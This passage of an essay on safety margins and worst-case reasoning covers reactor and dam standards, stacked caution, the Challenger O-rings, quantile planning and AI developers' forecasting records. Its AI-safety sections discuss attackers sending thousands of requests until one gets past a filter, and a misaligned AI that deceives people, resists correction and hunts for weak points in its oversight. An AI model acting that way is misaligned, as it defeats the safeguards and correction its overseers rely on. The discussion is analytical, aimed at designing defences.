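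Fifty-nine is the smallest number of runs that gives at least 95 per cent confidence that the hottest run is at or above the true 95th percentile. Each run has a 95 per cent chance of falling below that percentile, so the chance that all 59 do is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.9 per cent. With 58 runs the chance would be 5.1 per cent, which is slightly too high. If the hottest run is below 2,200 °F, the reactor passes. The method works whatever the shape of the distribution and however many inputs there are.

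Using so few runs usually makes the result more cautious than necessary. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, tried the rule on a distribution whose true 95th percentile was 1.645 and got 2.313, about 41 per cent too high. An analyst can reduce this excess by doing more runs. With 93, for instance, she can use the second-hottest result and keep the same confidence.

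The calculation assumes that the pipe has already broken, so the remaining 5 per cent is not the chance of a meltdown. The confidence level also covers only the uncertainty that analysts put into the model. If their input ranges are too narrow, running the model more times will not reveal this. Edinburgh's tram promoter had the same problem when it took a high percentile from a simulation based on optimistic estimates.

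The new method spread slowly. Eleven years after the change, the NRC (1999) reported that most evaluations still used the pessimistic models. Owners who didn't need extra power had little reason to pay for a new analysis.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed to go further. Its *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would let owners analyse the largest pipe breaks under normal operating conditions, without adding a margin for uncertainty. They would not have to assume that a piece of emergency equipment had failed or that outside power was lost, but they would still have to show that the reactor could cope with such a break. The agency's chairman said the proposal removes "unnecessary conservatism", according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

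To set the dividing line between ordinary and very large breaks, the NRC started from the break size expected about once in 100,000 years of operating a reactor, then moved the line towards larger breaks to allow for uncertainty. It had too little data to calculate how often breaks occur, so it relied on expert judgement. The proposal could improve safety if owners adjust their emergency systems to handle smaller, more likely breaks better, but the NRC acknowledges that other changes, such as raising a reactor's power, could increase the risk. Experts' record of underestimating failure rates is a reason to keep a generous allowance in the dividing line, especially if the analysis of breaks above the line has none.

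### The largest possible storm

American engineers design the most dangerous dams to survive the probable maximum precipitation, which official guidance defined as the most rain physically possible at a given place over a given time. The National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024) recommends abandoning that definition. The report found no compelling evidence that rainfall has an upper limit, and storms have exceeded some of the supposed maximums.

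Specialists estimate the maximum by taking the worst storms on record, deciding where else each could have happened and increasing the rainfall to allow for moister air. They have to judge how far a storm could move, and the estimate can depend heavily on a single storm. Estimates for much of the eastern United States depend on a 1942 storm at Smethport, Pennsylvania, where 780 millimetres of rain, measured with a mason jar, fell in four and a half hours.

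The National Academies committee proposes defining the probable maximum as a depth of rain that, in a specified climate, has an extremely low probability of being exceeded in any year. It estimates very roughly that the current maximums have between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 10 million chance of being exceeded each year, or between about 1 per cent and 0.001 per cent over 100 years. Two dams can therefore both meet the "maximum" standard even if one is a thousand times likelier to face a storm that exceeds it.

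Engineers have used the old standard for more than 75 years, and the National Academies call it successful because floods have so rarely exceeded what structures designed with it were built for. Increasing a storm's rainfall to account for moister air may also work as a safety factor, even though the science behind it is weak. The proposed replacement needs detailed climate models, which the Academies' committee expects to become good enough within the next decade. Rainfall records cover decades or perhaps a century or two, so they can't directly confirm the probability of a storm that should occur once in a million years. Large changes in the estimates could also make dam owners distrust the new method.

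Using a probability also means that somebody must decide how much risk is acceptable. The United States has more than 16,000 high-hazard dams, whose failure would probably kill people. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of facing a storm it could not survive, the country should expect about two catastrophic failures a year. The committee thinks the public would probably not accept that, and it leaves the choice of probability to federal and state agencies. Under the old definition, nobody had to make this choice because a worse storm was assumed to be impossible. In practice, each dam had a limited safety margin of unknown size.

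### Stacked caution

Several people often work on an estimate in turn, and each may add a margin without knowing what the others have added. The final estimate can be far more cautious than anyone intended.

Suppose the demand on a system is the product of five uncertain factors that are independent and equally spread. Each follows a lognormal distribution, meaning its logarithm is normally distributed. An engineer sets every factor at its 95th percentile, a value it has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding, and multiplies the five values.

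Multiplying the factors adds their logarithms. If each logarithm has a standard deviation of *s*, its 95th percentile is 1.645*s* above its average, and the sum of the five percentiles is 8.22*s* above the average of the sum. But independent variations partly cancel out, so the standard deviation of the sum is only √5 × *s*. The engineer's figure is therefore 8.22 / √5 ≈ 3.68 standard deviations above the average, and the real demand will exceed it only about once in 8,500 cases.

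| Number of factors | Chance of exceeding the result if each is set at its 95th percentile | Percentile needed for each to give a 95th percentile overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 95th |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 88th |
| 3 | 1 in 460 | 83rd |
| 4 | 1 in 2,000 | 79th |
| 5 | 1 in 8,500 | 77th |

If the 95th percentile of each of the five factors is twice its typical value, an engineer who assumes the 95th percentile for all of them will design for 2⁵, or 32, times the typical demand. Designing for the 95th percentile of overall demand would require only about 4.7 times. Whether the extra capacity is wasted depends on how bad a failure would be. For a garden shed it almost certainly is wasted, but the owner of a large dam might think even a 1 in 8,500 chance of demand exceeding the design is too high.

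Stacking is much less excessive when the factors tend to go wrong together. If the logarithms of the five factors have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the chance of exceeding the engineer's figure rises to about 1 in 60. If the factors always move together, the chance is 1 in 20, and setting each at its 95th percentile is exactly right. Errors in a plan may well be related, for example when one optimistic assumption about a new technology affects every part of the plan.

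People's cautious values may also be less cautious than they think, like the overconfident ranges in the studies that Kahneman and Tversky reviewed. If each supposed 95th percentile in this example were really the 77th, the stacked result would be the 95th percentile. But nobody could know whether the overconfidence had cancelled out the stacking, so it would be better for everyone to pass on an honest central estimate with a range, and for one person to add the margin at the end.

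Similarly, if a forecaster on a research team, her reviewer and their manager all correct the same estimate for the planning fallacy, they may correct it three times for one bias.

### The O-ring "safety factor"

A margin can also mislead people when they start to use it up. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the Space Shuttle's solid rocket boosters, and hot gas had damaged some of them on flights before Challenger's last. On a flight a year earlier, the gas had eroded one ring a third of the way through its radius. NASA claimed "a safety factor of three" because a ring in a test had failed only when it was cut a full radius deep.

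In his appendix on the Shuttle, Feynman objected that the O-rings were not supposed to erode at all. He argued that if a beam in a bridge cracks a third of the way through under the load the bridge was designed for, the design has failed, even if the bridge is still standing, and the crack is not evidence of a safety factor of three.

A cable with a safety factor of 3 can take three times its expected load, and the engineer knows roughly what determines that load. NASA didn't understand what determined the depth of O-ring erosion, so it had no grounds for expecting the erosion on the next flight to be at most three times as deep as on the last. Some of the measurements behind its formula for predicting the damage were about twice as high as the formula's predictions. Gas could also blow past an O-ring without eroding it all the way through, in which case the remaining rubber would be no protection.

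The NRC also relied on a margin when it let reactor owners keep a faulty cooling formula. But it had compared the old models with separate, realistic calculations, and it limited how much of the margin later changes could remove. By contrast, NASA's main evidence that an eroded O-ring was safe was that earlier Shuttle flights had returned safely. NASA should have treated the first eroded O-ring as a failed test and stopped flying until it knew why hot gas was reaching the seal.

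## When a corrected estimate is enough and when to assume the worst

A planner who has a record of past results and knows how bad each kind of error would be can calculate how large a margin to leave. She needs an additional reason to assume the worst, such as an opponent or a possible outcome that nobody could accept.

### Setting a margin from the costs of error

Suppose an AI company plans ten weeks of safety tests for a new model. It has to announce a release date now, and it will not release the model until the tests are complete. If the tests finish after that date, each week of delay costs the company *u*, because it has to compensate customers. If they finish before that date, each week of waiting costs it *o*, because the finished model earns nothing until its release.

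Let *F* be the probability that the tests finish within the planned time. Adding a week to the plan saves *u* if the tests need it and wastes *o* if they don't, so the extra week is worth adding as long as

*u* × (1 − *F*) > *o* × *F*.

The two sides are equal when *F* = *u*/(*u* + *o*), and the company should stop there. It should plan for the P50 if a missing week costs the same as a spare one, and for the P90 if a missing week costs nine times as much.

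The company needs its record of past test programmes to turn this into weeks. Suppose its median programme took 1.3 times as long as planned, and the ratio of actual to planned time is lognormal, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for its logarithm. If the new programme is planned to take 10 weeks, the percentile that lies *z* standard deviations above the mean of a normal distribution is 10 × 1.3 × e^(0.5*z*) weeks.

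| Cost of a missing week, in spare weeks | Percentile to plan for | Length of plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P50 | 13 weeks |
| 4 | P80 | 20 weeks |
| 9 | P90 | 25 weeks |
| 99 | P99 | 42 weeks |
| 999 | P99.9 | 61 weeks |

The last column has no maximum, so the company can't set a date by planning for the worst case. At a ratio of a million to one, the plan would be about 140 weeks long, and a higher ratio would make it even longer.

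The planning fallacy accounts for only a small part of these margins. At nine to one, the company adds 15 weeks to its ten-week plan, and three of those weeks correct the typical error. The other 12 come from the spread of past results and the high cost of being late. A company whose plans were right in the median case, but whose results varied just as much, would still need 19 weeks.

Too much caution also has a price. At nine to one, these are the average costs of five possible plans, measured in spare weeks:

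| Length of plan | Average cost |
|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 50 |
| 13 weeks | 35 |
| 20 weeks | 19 |
| 25 weeks | 17 |
| 42 weeks | 28 |

Planning for 42 weeks costs about 60 per cent more than planning for 25. Planning for 20 weeks costs only 12 per cent more than planning for 25, so the company doesn't need to know the ratio of costs very precisely.

The rule assumes that each week of overrun is as bad as the one before. A space probe that misses its launch window by one day may have to wait two years for the next, so its planners should weigh the drawbacks of scheduling extra time against the chance of missing the date at all. The calculation also only helps choose which date to announce. If the company were willing to release the model before finishing the tests, it would have to consider the harm an undetected fault could do, which may depend little on how many weeks of testing it skipped.

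### When extreme results dominate

A lognormal distribution may make very long delays look too rare. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, studied 5,392 information technology projects completed between 2002 and 2014. They found that the largest overruns follow a power law, which has a heavier tail. Among projects that cost more than twice their estimate, the chance of costing more than *x* times the estimate is roughly (2/*x*)^1.3. (They give the exponent as 2.3 because they describe the density of the distribution. The exponent for the chance of exceeding a value is one lower.)

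In a power law with exponent α, the chance of exceeding a budget is proportional to the budget raised to the power −α. To cut that chance by a factor of 20, from 1 in 5 to 1 in 100, a manager has to multiply the budget by 20^(1/α), which is ten when α is 1.3. With that exponent, if all she knows is that her project has already cost twice its estimate, she faces a 1 in 5 chance of spending more than about 7 times the estimate and a 1 in 100 chance of more than about 69 times.

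She can't use this factor to get from the P80 to the P99 of all IT projects, because the power law fits only costs above twice the estimate. In the sample of 2026, fewer than one IT project in five overran by more than 50 per cent, so the P80 is below 1.5 times the estimate.

Delays had a thinner tail than cost overruns. For the 962 projects with schedule data, the exponent was 2.3, which makes the factor about 3.7. If the ten-week test plan kept its P80 of 20 weeks but had a tail like this, its P90 would rise only from 25 weeks to 27, while its P99 would rise from 42 to 73. A company with costs of nine to one would therefore need only two more weeks, but one with costs of 99 to one would need 31 more.

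A heavy tail is a separate problem from the planning fallacy. In this sample, managers had usually presented their estimates as the most likely result, and the median project cost about what they had estimated. A P50 uplift based on this record would therefore be close to zero, even though the average project cost 1.8 times its estimate.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that the extreme overruns come from connections between the parts of an IT system. They simulated a project with 300 components, of which about half had no connections and one was connected to 75 others. In each of 5,000 runs, a random component went over budget, and the overrun spread to the components linked to it. The largest total overruns roughly followed a power law, although the initial overruns did not. A chain reaction could therefore produce a heavy tail even if nobody was optimistic. But the researchers chose the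 size of the largest initial overrun to match their data, and they have not tested the explanation inside real projects.

Their further conclusion that IT overruns have no true average is doubtful. Whether an average exists depends on the most extreme values, and the exponent was low enough to rule one out only when they started the tail between 7.1 and 18.8 times the estimate. With the best-fitting starting point, the distribution has an average, though its variance is infinite.

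*The law of regression to the tail* (Flyvbjerg, 2020) describes the same pattern in earthquakes, pandemics, floods and wars. Regression to the mean is the tendency for more ordinary results to follow an extreme one. Flyvbjerg uses "regression to the tail" for cases where an event worse than any on record will come sooner or later. *Regression to the Tail* (2020) applies the idea to the cost of the Olympic Games.

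If Flyvbjerg is right, a heavy tail is a poor reason for assuming the worst, because any worst case a planner picks will eventually prove too mild. He recommends "cutting the tail", which means acting early to stop an event from growing, and avoiding such risks altogether where possible. He would build wind farms before nuclear plants, and in a pandemic he would rather have one lockdown too many than one too few.

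He defends the lockdowns by comparing costs. The US government values a saved life at 10 million dollars, so he would keep spending on prevention as long as saving 100 lives cost less than a billion dollars. The quantile rule rests on the same reasoning, applied here to a case where doing too little is very harmful. The company with the test plan could limit its worst-case delay by deciding now to abandon the model if the tests are still unfinished after 40 weeks.

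### When nobody knows the probabilities

The quantile rule needs probabilities. For choices made without them, the philosopher John Rawls considered a rule called maximin, which means comparing the options by their worst outcomes and choosing the one whose worst outcome is least bad. He thought it made sense only under special conditions:

- The chooser has no reliable way to estimate the probabilities.
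- One option guarantees an acceptable result, and the chooser cares little about getting more than that.
- Every other option could end in a result that the chooser could not accept.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner used these conditions in 2006 to defend a precautionary principle for threats such as climate change. He added that the feared outcomes have to be realistic. Jeroen Hopster notes that other philosophers impose the same limit under other names, such as the "anti-paranoia requirement". Without this limit, maximin could forbid every option. For example, releasing a medical AI system might cause a disaster, but withholding it might leave the world defenceless against a pandemic that the system would have stopped.

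The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that maximin leads to absurd choices. Someone with a dull, badly paid job in New York is offered a much better one in Chicago, but has to fly there to take it. The worst outcome of going is death in a plane crash, so under maximin they should stay, however unlikely a crash is. The example is a good argument against using maximin everywhere, but it doesn't meet Rawls's conditions, because we know roughly how often planes crash and the traveller cares a great deal about the better job.

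Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, raises a different objection to precautionary principles, that precautions create risks of their own. A government that closes its nuclear plants because a meltdown would be intolerable may cause more deaths from coal smoke. Gardiner's conditions partly answer this objection because they require the safer option to be acceptable too, but few real decisions meet them. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further and denies that precaution rests on any single principle. It argues that a handful of practices from navigation match our intuitions better.

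Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, distinguishes two reasons for paying special attention to bad outcomes. One is ambiguity aversion, where people who can't give precise probabilities decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. The other is risk avoidance, where people give bad outcomes extra weight even when the probabilities are clear.

For example, suppose a company can release either a product worth 100 if it works and nothing if it fails, or a safer version that is certain to be worth 60. An ambiguity-averse manager who knows only that the chance of failure is between 10 and 50 per cent uses 50 per cent, so she values the riskier product at 50 and chooses the safer one. A risk-avoiding manager who knows that the chance of failure is 20 per cent might treat it as 45 per cent, value the riskier product at 55 and make the same choice. If the safer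 version were worth only 40, both managers would release the riskier product. Under maximin, they would choose the safer version even if it were worth 1.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* concludes that risk avoidance is the better foundation, and shows how to give worst cases more weight without ignoring other outcomes. This approach seems more useful than maximin for most safety decisions, because it still allows a large enough benefit to outweigh a small enough risk.

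The planning fallacy doesn't support either of Buchak's reasons. Anyone with the record of past overruns needed to correct for it already has rough probabilities, which weakens the case for ambiguity aversion. That record also can't show how much extra weight a bad outcome should get.

Rawls later gave the lack of probabilities only a minor role and rested his argument mainly on the other two conditions. For advanced AI, human extinction is clearly a result that nobody could accept. It is harder to find an option that guarantees an acceptable result, because a company that stops its own work can't guarantee one while its competitors continue. And many people care a great deal about the benefits they would give up, such as cures for diseases.

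Another argument for extreme caution is that developers may get only one attempt at making a superintelligent AI safe. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* illustrates this with the example of someone building a steam-powered vehicle in 1765, knowing that any mistake will be fatal. Earlier steam engines pumped water, so experience with them would not have taught anyone to fit brakes. Cugnot built a steam vehicle without brakes and allegedly crashed it into a wall.

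If the argument is right, failure would do far more harm than delay, and its cause may be something nobody has seen before. Both are reasons for a large margin, whether or not inventors are optimistic. But a large margin in one part of a system can't replace a missing safeguard in another, just as a stronger boiler would not have saved a driver who had no brakes.

### When someone is searching for the weak point

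An opponent can make a rare failure almost certain by trying repeatedly. If a filter blocks 99.9 per cent of harmful requests to an AI system, someone who sends one such request at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting it through. Someone who sends 5,000 different ones has a chance of 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent, of getting at least one through, and an attacker who learns from each refusal will need fewer. Against such opponents, the filter's average performance matters much less than its performance on the requests it is worst at blocking.

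In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Shlegeris argues that a misaligned AI would be an opponent of this kind, so overseers achieve very little if they block some of its strategies but leave others open. He treats the process that trains the AI differently, because it isn't trying to produce a dangerous model. If half of the models that training might produce are safe, the developer has an even chance of getting a safe one. The risk there depends on how common dangerous models are, so assuming the worst would be a mistake.

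A commenter on his post pointed out that the distinction weakens when developers keep training new models. If each training run had a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a model that could seize power, the chance of at least one such model would reach 50 per cent after about 700 runs. This still isn't a worst-case assumption, because the result depends on the chance per run and the number of runs.

Yudkowsky has long argued that AI alignment needs a security mindset, the habit of asking how an attacker could break a system. He doesn't accept that things will probably be fine if only a small fraction of an AI's possible actions would be devastating, because an AI that is looking for those actions will find them.

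But Yudkowsky recommends worst-case reasoning only in some situations. In a debate about whether random choices can improve an algorithm, he wrote that someone who has a probability distribution should work with it, and that optimising for the worst case makes little sense where there is no adversary. This fits his advice to correct a schedule by the outside view and then accept the answer, since late deliveries and bad weather may ruin a schedule but are not the work of an adversary.

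Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, replied that the opponent doesn't have to be especially clever. A person who keeps losing at rock-paper-scissors can stop losing, on average, against any player by choosing moves at random. This worst-case strategy is reasonable because it gives up so little, though someone who could predict a weak opponent's moves would do better by exploiting them.

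Another commenter on Shlegeris's post said that security mindset doesn't require assuming the worst. On this view, a defender gives every possibility a realistic probability, which includes the chance that someone will deliberately cause it, and then allows for possibilities she has missed. That better describes what most defenders can do, because they have limited money and have to decide which gaps to close first.

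In planning, too, some people try to defeat the correction. For example, a promoter may lower his estimate because he expects an uplift to be added to it. But we can't tell from a record of overruns alone whether a planner did this or was sincerely hopeful.

### Worst cases as a research method

Researchers can also study a worst case without expecting it to happen, just as a cryptographer designs for an eavesdropper on every message. Shlegeris gives an example from AI safety, in which people developing a certain kind of training method assume they will have no tools for seeing how a model works inside. They may well expect to have such tools, but they want a method that doesn't rely on them.

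Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, applies the approach to the whole problem in *My research methodology*. He wants to prevent "egregious misalignment", in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists correction. Most proposals for preventing it depend on facts about what neural networks learn and how they change as they grow. Christiano looks for training methods that would work whatever those facts turn out to be. A method passes only if nobody can tell a plausible story in which it causes egregious misalignment, which he acknowledges is a much higher bar.

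Such methods have a practical advantage, which Steinhardt illustrates with ordinary software. A component that handles every valid input correctly can go into many different programs. One that works only if its inputs follow a certain probability distribution is harder to reuse, because a programmer can check whether a single input is valid but can't tell from one input which distribution it came from.

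However, a pessimistic enough assumption can leave a problem with no solution. Commenting on Shlegeris's post, Steinhardt wrote that he expects most worst-case assumptions to make the alignment problem impossible. He is more hopeful that assumptions based on experiments will continue to hold as AI becomes more capable. At the time, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was trying to make language models robust against attackers. Steinhardt thought full robustness was impossible with the techniques then available, but he liked the project because the researchers would learn from trying.

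If the future can be anything at all, no machine learning method can guarantee good predictions. Another commenter replied that a more modest guarantee is possible, namely low regret. Regret is the difference between a method's results and those of the best adviser it could have followed, judged in hindsight.

Suppose ten forecasters each predict every day whether it will rain. A known algorithm picks one forecaster to follow at random each day, favouring those who have been right most often so far. Over 1,000 days, its expected number of mistakes exceeds the best forecaster's by at most √(1,000 × ln 10 / 2), or about 34, even if an opponent controls the weather. If the best forecaster is wrong 400 times, the algorithm can be expected to make up to about 434 mistakes. The guarantee is useful because it only requires the algorithm to do nearly as well as the best forecaster, even if that forecaster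 predicts badly.

Christiano also limits what he asks for. When the stories of failure seem to make alignment impossible, he may add an assumption about the world and discard the stories that violate it. Cryptographers do the same when they assume that an eavesdropper doesn't already have the secret key. Some of Christiano's readers think the field is too reluctant to add such assumptions.

A researcher choosing a worst case to study has to ask whether the problem is still solvable under that assumption and whether a solution would also work in easier conditions. Neither question depends on whether researchers are optimistic.

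### Assuming the worst about only part of a problem

One commenter on Shlegeris's post proposed planning for a quantile, as a middle course between the average case and the worst case. Engineers who run large websites already do this when they track, for example, the response time that 99 per cent of requests stay below. The commenter thought theorists and machine-learning researchers used the idea too little.

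One can also be pessimistic only about what is unknown. Steinhardt gave the example of his own paper with Liang, *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (2016). It shows how to estimate a model's error rate on new data without knowing the right answers, even if the new data are very different from the training data. Its main assumption is that the model draws on three sources of information that are independent of one another once the right answer is fixed.

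In a simplified case, two programs sort photographs into cats and dogs, each with the same unknown accuracy *a*, and they make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of *a*² + (1 − *a*)². If they agree on 82 per cent of the photographs, *a* is either 90 or 10 per cent, since 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. Assuming that they do better than chance, it is 90 per cent. If the programs differ in accuracy, a third one provides enough rates of agreement to work out all three accuracies.

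The estimate depends on the assumption of independence. Two programs that always make the same mistakes agree on every photograph, and the method would give them a perfect score however bad they were. Steinhardt later wrote that the paper's statistical assumptions weren't really reasonable, which made the method much too brittle in practice.

Conservative Bayesian inference, a technique for assessing safety-critical software, applies the same idea to an engineer's beliefs. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires her to assign a probability to every possible failure rate before testing. With the conservative method, she states only the beliefs she can defend, and the calculation uses the least favourable probabilities consistent with them.

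For instance, she may be 90 per cent confident that a program fails at most once in 10,000 uses, and want to know how sure she can be that it fails at most once in 1,000. The least favourable possibility is that the 90 per cent sits exactly at 1 in 10,000 and the other 10 per cent just above 1 in 1,000. After *n* uses without a failure, her confidence should be

0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ).

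This comes to 96 per cent after 1,000 uses and 99 per cent after 3,000. If she had assumed the worst about the program regardless of the evidence, she would have learned nothing from testing it.

The method can still be very strict. If she asks about the lower rate of 1 in 10,000, her confidence stays at 90 per cent however long she tests, because the calculation places the remaining 10 per cent of probability at a failure rate so close to 1 in 10,000 that testing can't tell the two rates apart.

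Her starting confidence also has to be sound, and experts tend to be overconfident. If she should have started at 70 per cent instead of 90, her confidence after 3,000 uses should be 97 per cent instead of 99. A record of how her earlier judgements turned out would help her choose the starting figure, much as a record of overruns helps a planner. She can then reserve pessimistic assumptions for the parts of the problem for which she has no record.

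### Correcting the same bias twice

Before adding a correction, a planner has to know what the estimate already includes. The IT estimates that Flyvbjerg and colleagues studied typically contained a contingency of up to 15 per cent, so an uplift based on their data is meant for estimates with a similar contingency. It would correct too little if applied to an estimate with no contingency.

The opposite mistake is to take an uplift measured on plans without slack and apply it to a plan that already has some. Suppose the ten-week test plan includes two spare weeks, but the company measured its past delays from plans with none. The median forecast is then 1.3 × 8, or 10.4 weeks. Multiplying all ten weeks by 1.3 would give 13 weeks, which allows for the usual delay twice.

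The error grows quickly when people pass estimates on without explaining them. Suppose the test team has already done the full calculation and reports its P90 of 25 weeks. A manager mistakes this for an ordinary optimistic estimate, so he multiplies it by 1.3 to correct for optimism and by 1.9 to get what he thinks is the P90. He plans for 61 weeks, which the tests would exceed about once in 1,000 cases instead of once in ten. He is acting as if a missing week were 999 times as bad as a spare one, although the company had settled on nine times.

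A research assumption can also end up in a forecast by mistake. A researcher designs a safety method for a world without tools for looking inside AI models, and gives it a 20 per cent chance of working there. She thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that such tools will exist, and that with them the method would have a 70 per cent chance of working. Her overall estimate is therefore 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 50 per cent. If she quotes only the 20 per cent, a colleague may lower it to allow for the planning fallacy, although it already assumes that the tools won't exist. He should apply his correction to the 50 per cent instead.

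## Whether AI developers show the same bias

Correcting a forecast requires a record of earlier forecasts, and AI developers have only recently begun to produce one. They have forecast how long safety work will take, when AI will reach a given level of ability and how well safeguards will hold. "Too optimistic" means something different in each case. A schedule is too optimistic if the work takes longer than planned, and a judgement about a safeguard is too optimistic if the safeguard fails more often than expected. For capabilities, the meaning depends on what the forecaster hopes for. A company that sells AI hopes for fast progress, so its forecast is too optimistic if progress is slower than it predicted. Someone who needs time for safety work is too optimistic if progress is faster than she predicted.

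### How long safety work takes

In July 2023 OpenAI gave itself four years to work out how to ensure that AI systems much smarter than people follow human intentions. Its *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use it to solve the rest of the problem. OpenAI called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and said it was optimistic, though success wasn't guaranteed. It would consider the problem solved only if its evidence convinced other researchers in machine learning and safety.

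Leike told Filan (2023) in *24*, a podcast interview, that the team chose the deadline because it wanted a goal that felt achievable and would still be useful if AI improved very fast. The team did not base it on the record of earlier research. Leike worked backwards from the deadline to a plan in which the team should know which techniques to use by mid-2025 and have nearly finished the automated researcher by mid-2026. That left about two years for the open research questions, after which most of the work would be engineering.

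Leike put the chance that some version of the plan would succeed at 85 per cent, up from about 60 per cent a year earlier. Traders on a play-money prediction market put it at 15 per cent, but that was for success within four years, so both figures could be reasonable. He gave five reasons for his optimism, including that researchers could measure their progress and that checking research is easier than doing it. These are good reasons, but they all concern the problem itself, and none involves comparing the plan with other attempts to solve an open scientific problem by a fixed date, so this was a forecast from the inside view.

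OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike had resigned, and reassigned its remaining members. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team, it never received anything close to the promised computing power and managers repeatedly refused its requests for more. One source said nobody had told the team whether the 20 per cent would come in equal yearly shares or mostly in the fourth year. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Leike complained publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

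This is weak evidence that the researchers misjudged how hard alignment is, because they never got to carry out their plan. The forecast was wrong in assuming that the company would keep the team together and give it the resources it needed. In the outside view, the project still counts as a failure, as do those of the curriculum teams that gave up.

OpenAI's original deadline is July 2027. Ten months before it, the company's chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He also hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026).

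Anthropic, a rival developer, has left a more useful record. Since February 2026 it has published a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes these as ambitious but achievable goals that the company will grade openly, and not as hard commitments. Anthropic's *Previous goals* gives the results up to 19 October 2026:

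| Goal | Target date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how data retention affects safety | 1 April 2026 | Finished 29 March |
| Choose and begin long-term security projects | 1 April 2026 | Finished by 2 April |
| Proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Recorded as met on 8 July |
| First phase of a highly secure research environment | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | Mostly achieved, without the planned work on physical security |
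| Prototype for checking which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Achieved |
| Automated search for ways around the safeguards on biological and chemical weapons | 1 January 2027 | Finished 6 October 2026 |
| Oversight of training data and tests of alignment | 1 October 2026 | Retired 19 October, with some parts done less than intended |

Anthropic did much better than the thesis students. It met most of these goals by the target date or within about a week after it, and finished the automated search in 72 per cent of the time allowed, although it had expressed only moderate confidence. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons.

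The secure research environment is the clearest delay. Anthropic first set a deadline 43 days away, then moved it to 181 days from the same starting point, about four times as long. It announced the change ten days before the first deadline and explained that it had moved resources to a broader security goal. That may well have been the right decision, but having a specific explanation doesn't rule out the planning fallacy, since the students also had one for each delay.

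Anthropic had expressed high confidence in some of the work included in the retired goal. It had planned to thoroughly test its arguments for the alignment of its AI, Claude, but reported testing them less extensively than intended. It also stopped routinely checking samples of training data against Claude's published principles, because the checks had found nothing that its other reviews missed.

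Seven goals are too few to give a reliable uplift, and these may be easier to forecast than most safety research because they mainly involved reports and prototypes due within months. Anthropic also chose the dates and graded the results itself. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic said falling short would "reflect poorly", which gives the company a reason to choose dates it can meet. A team may also choose a date it has only an even chance of meeting to make itself work faster, so a target is not necessarily a forecast.

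The timing of the remaining goals matters more than these small delays. Anthropic thinks it plausible that its systems could automate the work of large teams of top researchers as soon as early 2027. It aims to finish a wide range of security improvements by July 2027. If both dates are right, these systems could arrive several months before Anthropic finishes the improvements.

A safety team's spare time can be used up by errors in two forecasts, one for its own work and one for the AI that needs the safeguards. Suppose the team expects to finish in 12 months and expects the AI in 18. If the work takes 30 per cent longer than planned, it will finish after 15.6 months. If the AI also arrives 20 per cent sooner than expected, it will arrive after 14.4 months. Together, these modest errors turn six spare months into a shortfall of 1.2 months.

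### When capabilities arrive

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in subjects such as AI and pandemics, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored their answers to 38 questions resolved by mid-2025 and found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

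The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models did much better than both experts and superforecasters had expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. Depending on the test, the experts had on average given AI's eventual score a probability of between 21 and 44 per cent, and the superforecasters between 7 and 20 per cent.

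These results may be weaker evidence of bias than they look. Events given a 10 per cent probability should happen one time in ten, and the same improvements in language models raised all three scores, so the results arguably amount to one surprise rather than three. But forecasts have since kept moving in the same direction. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey of a different panel in April and May 2026, found that both experts and superforecasters expected more impact from AI than they had nine months earlier.

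Underestimating AI progress is almost the reverse of the planning fallacy, since the forecasters expected other people's work to take longer than it did, as did the observers in Buehler and colleagues' experiments. But this error is dangerous for anyone planning safety work, because it leaves them less time than they expected.

Other outside forecasters have expected faster progress than occurred. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress accelerates and may end in human extinction. Early in 2026 Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland graded its predictions for 2025 and estimated that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as predicted. At that pace, something they expected within 12 months would take about 18. This resembles an ordinary overrun, but wishful thinking is an unlikely cause, because they were warning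 against the future they described.

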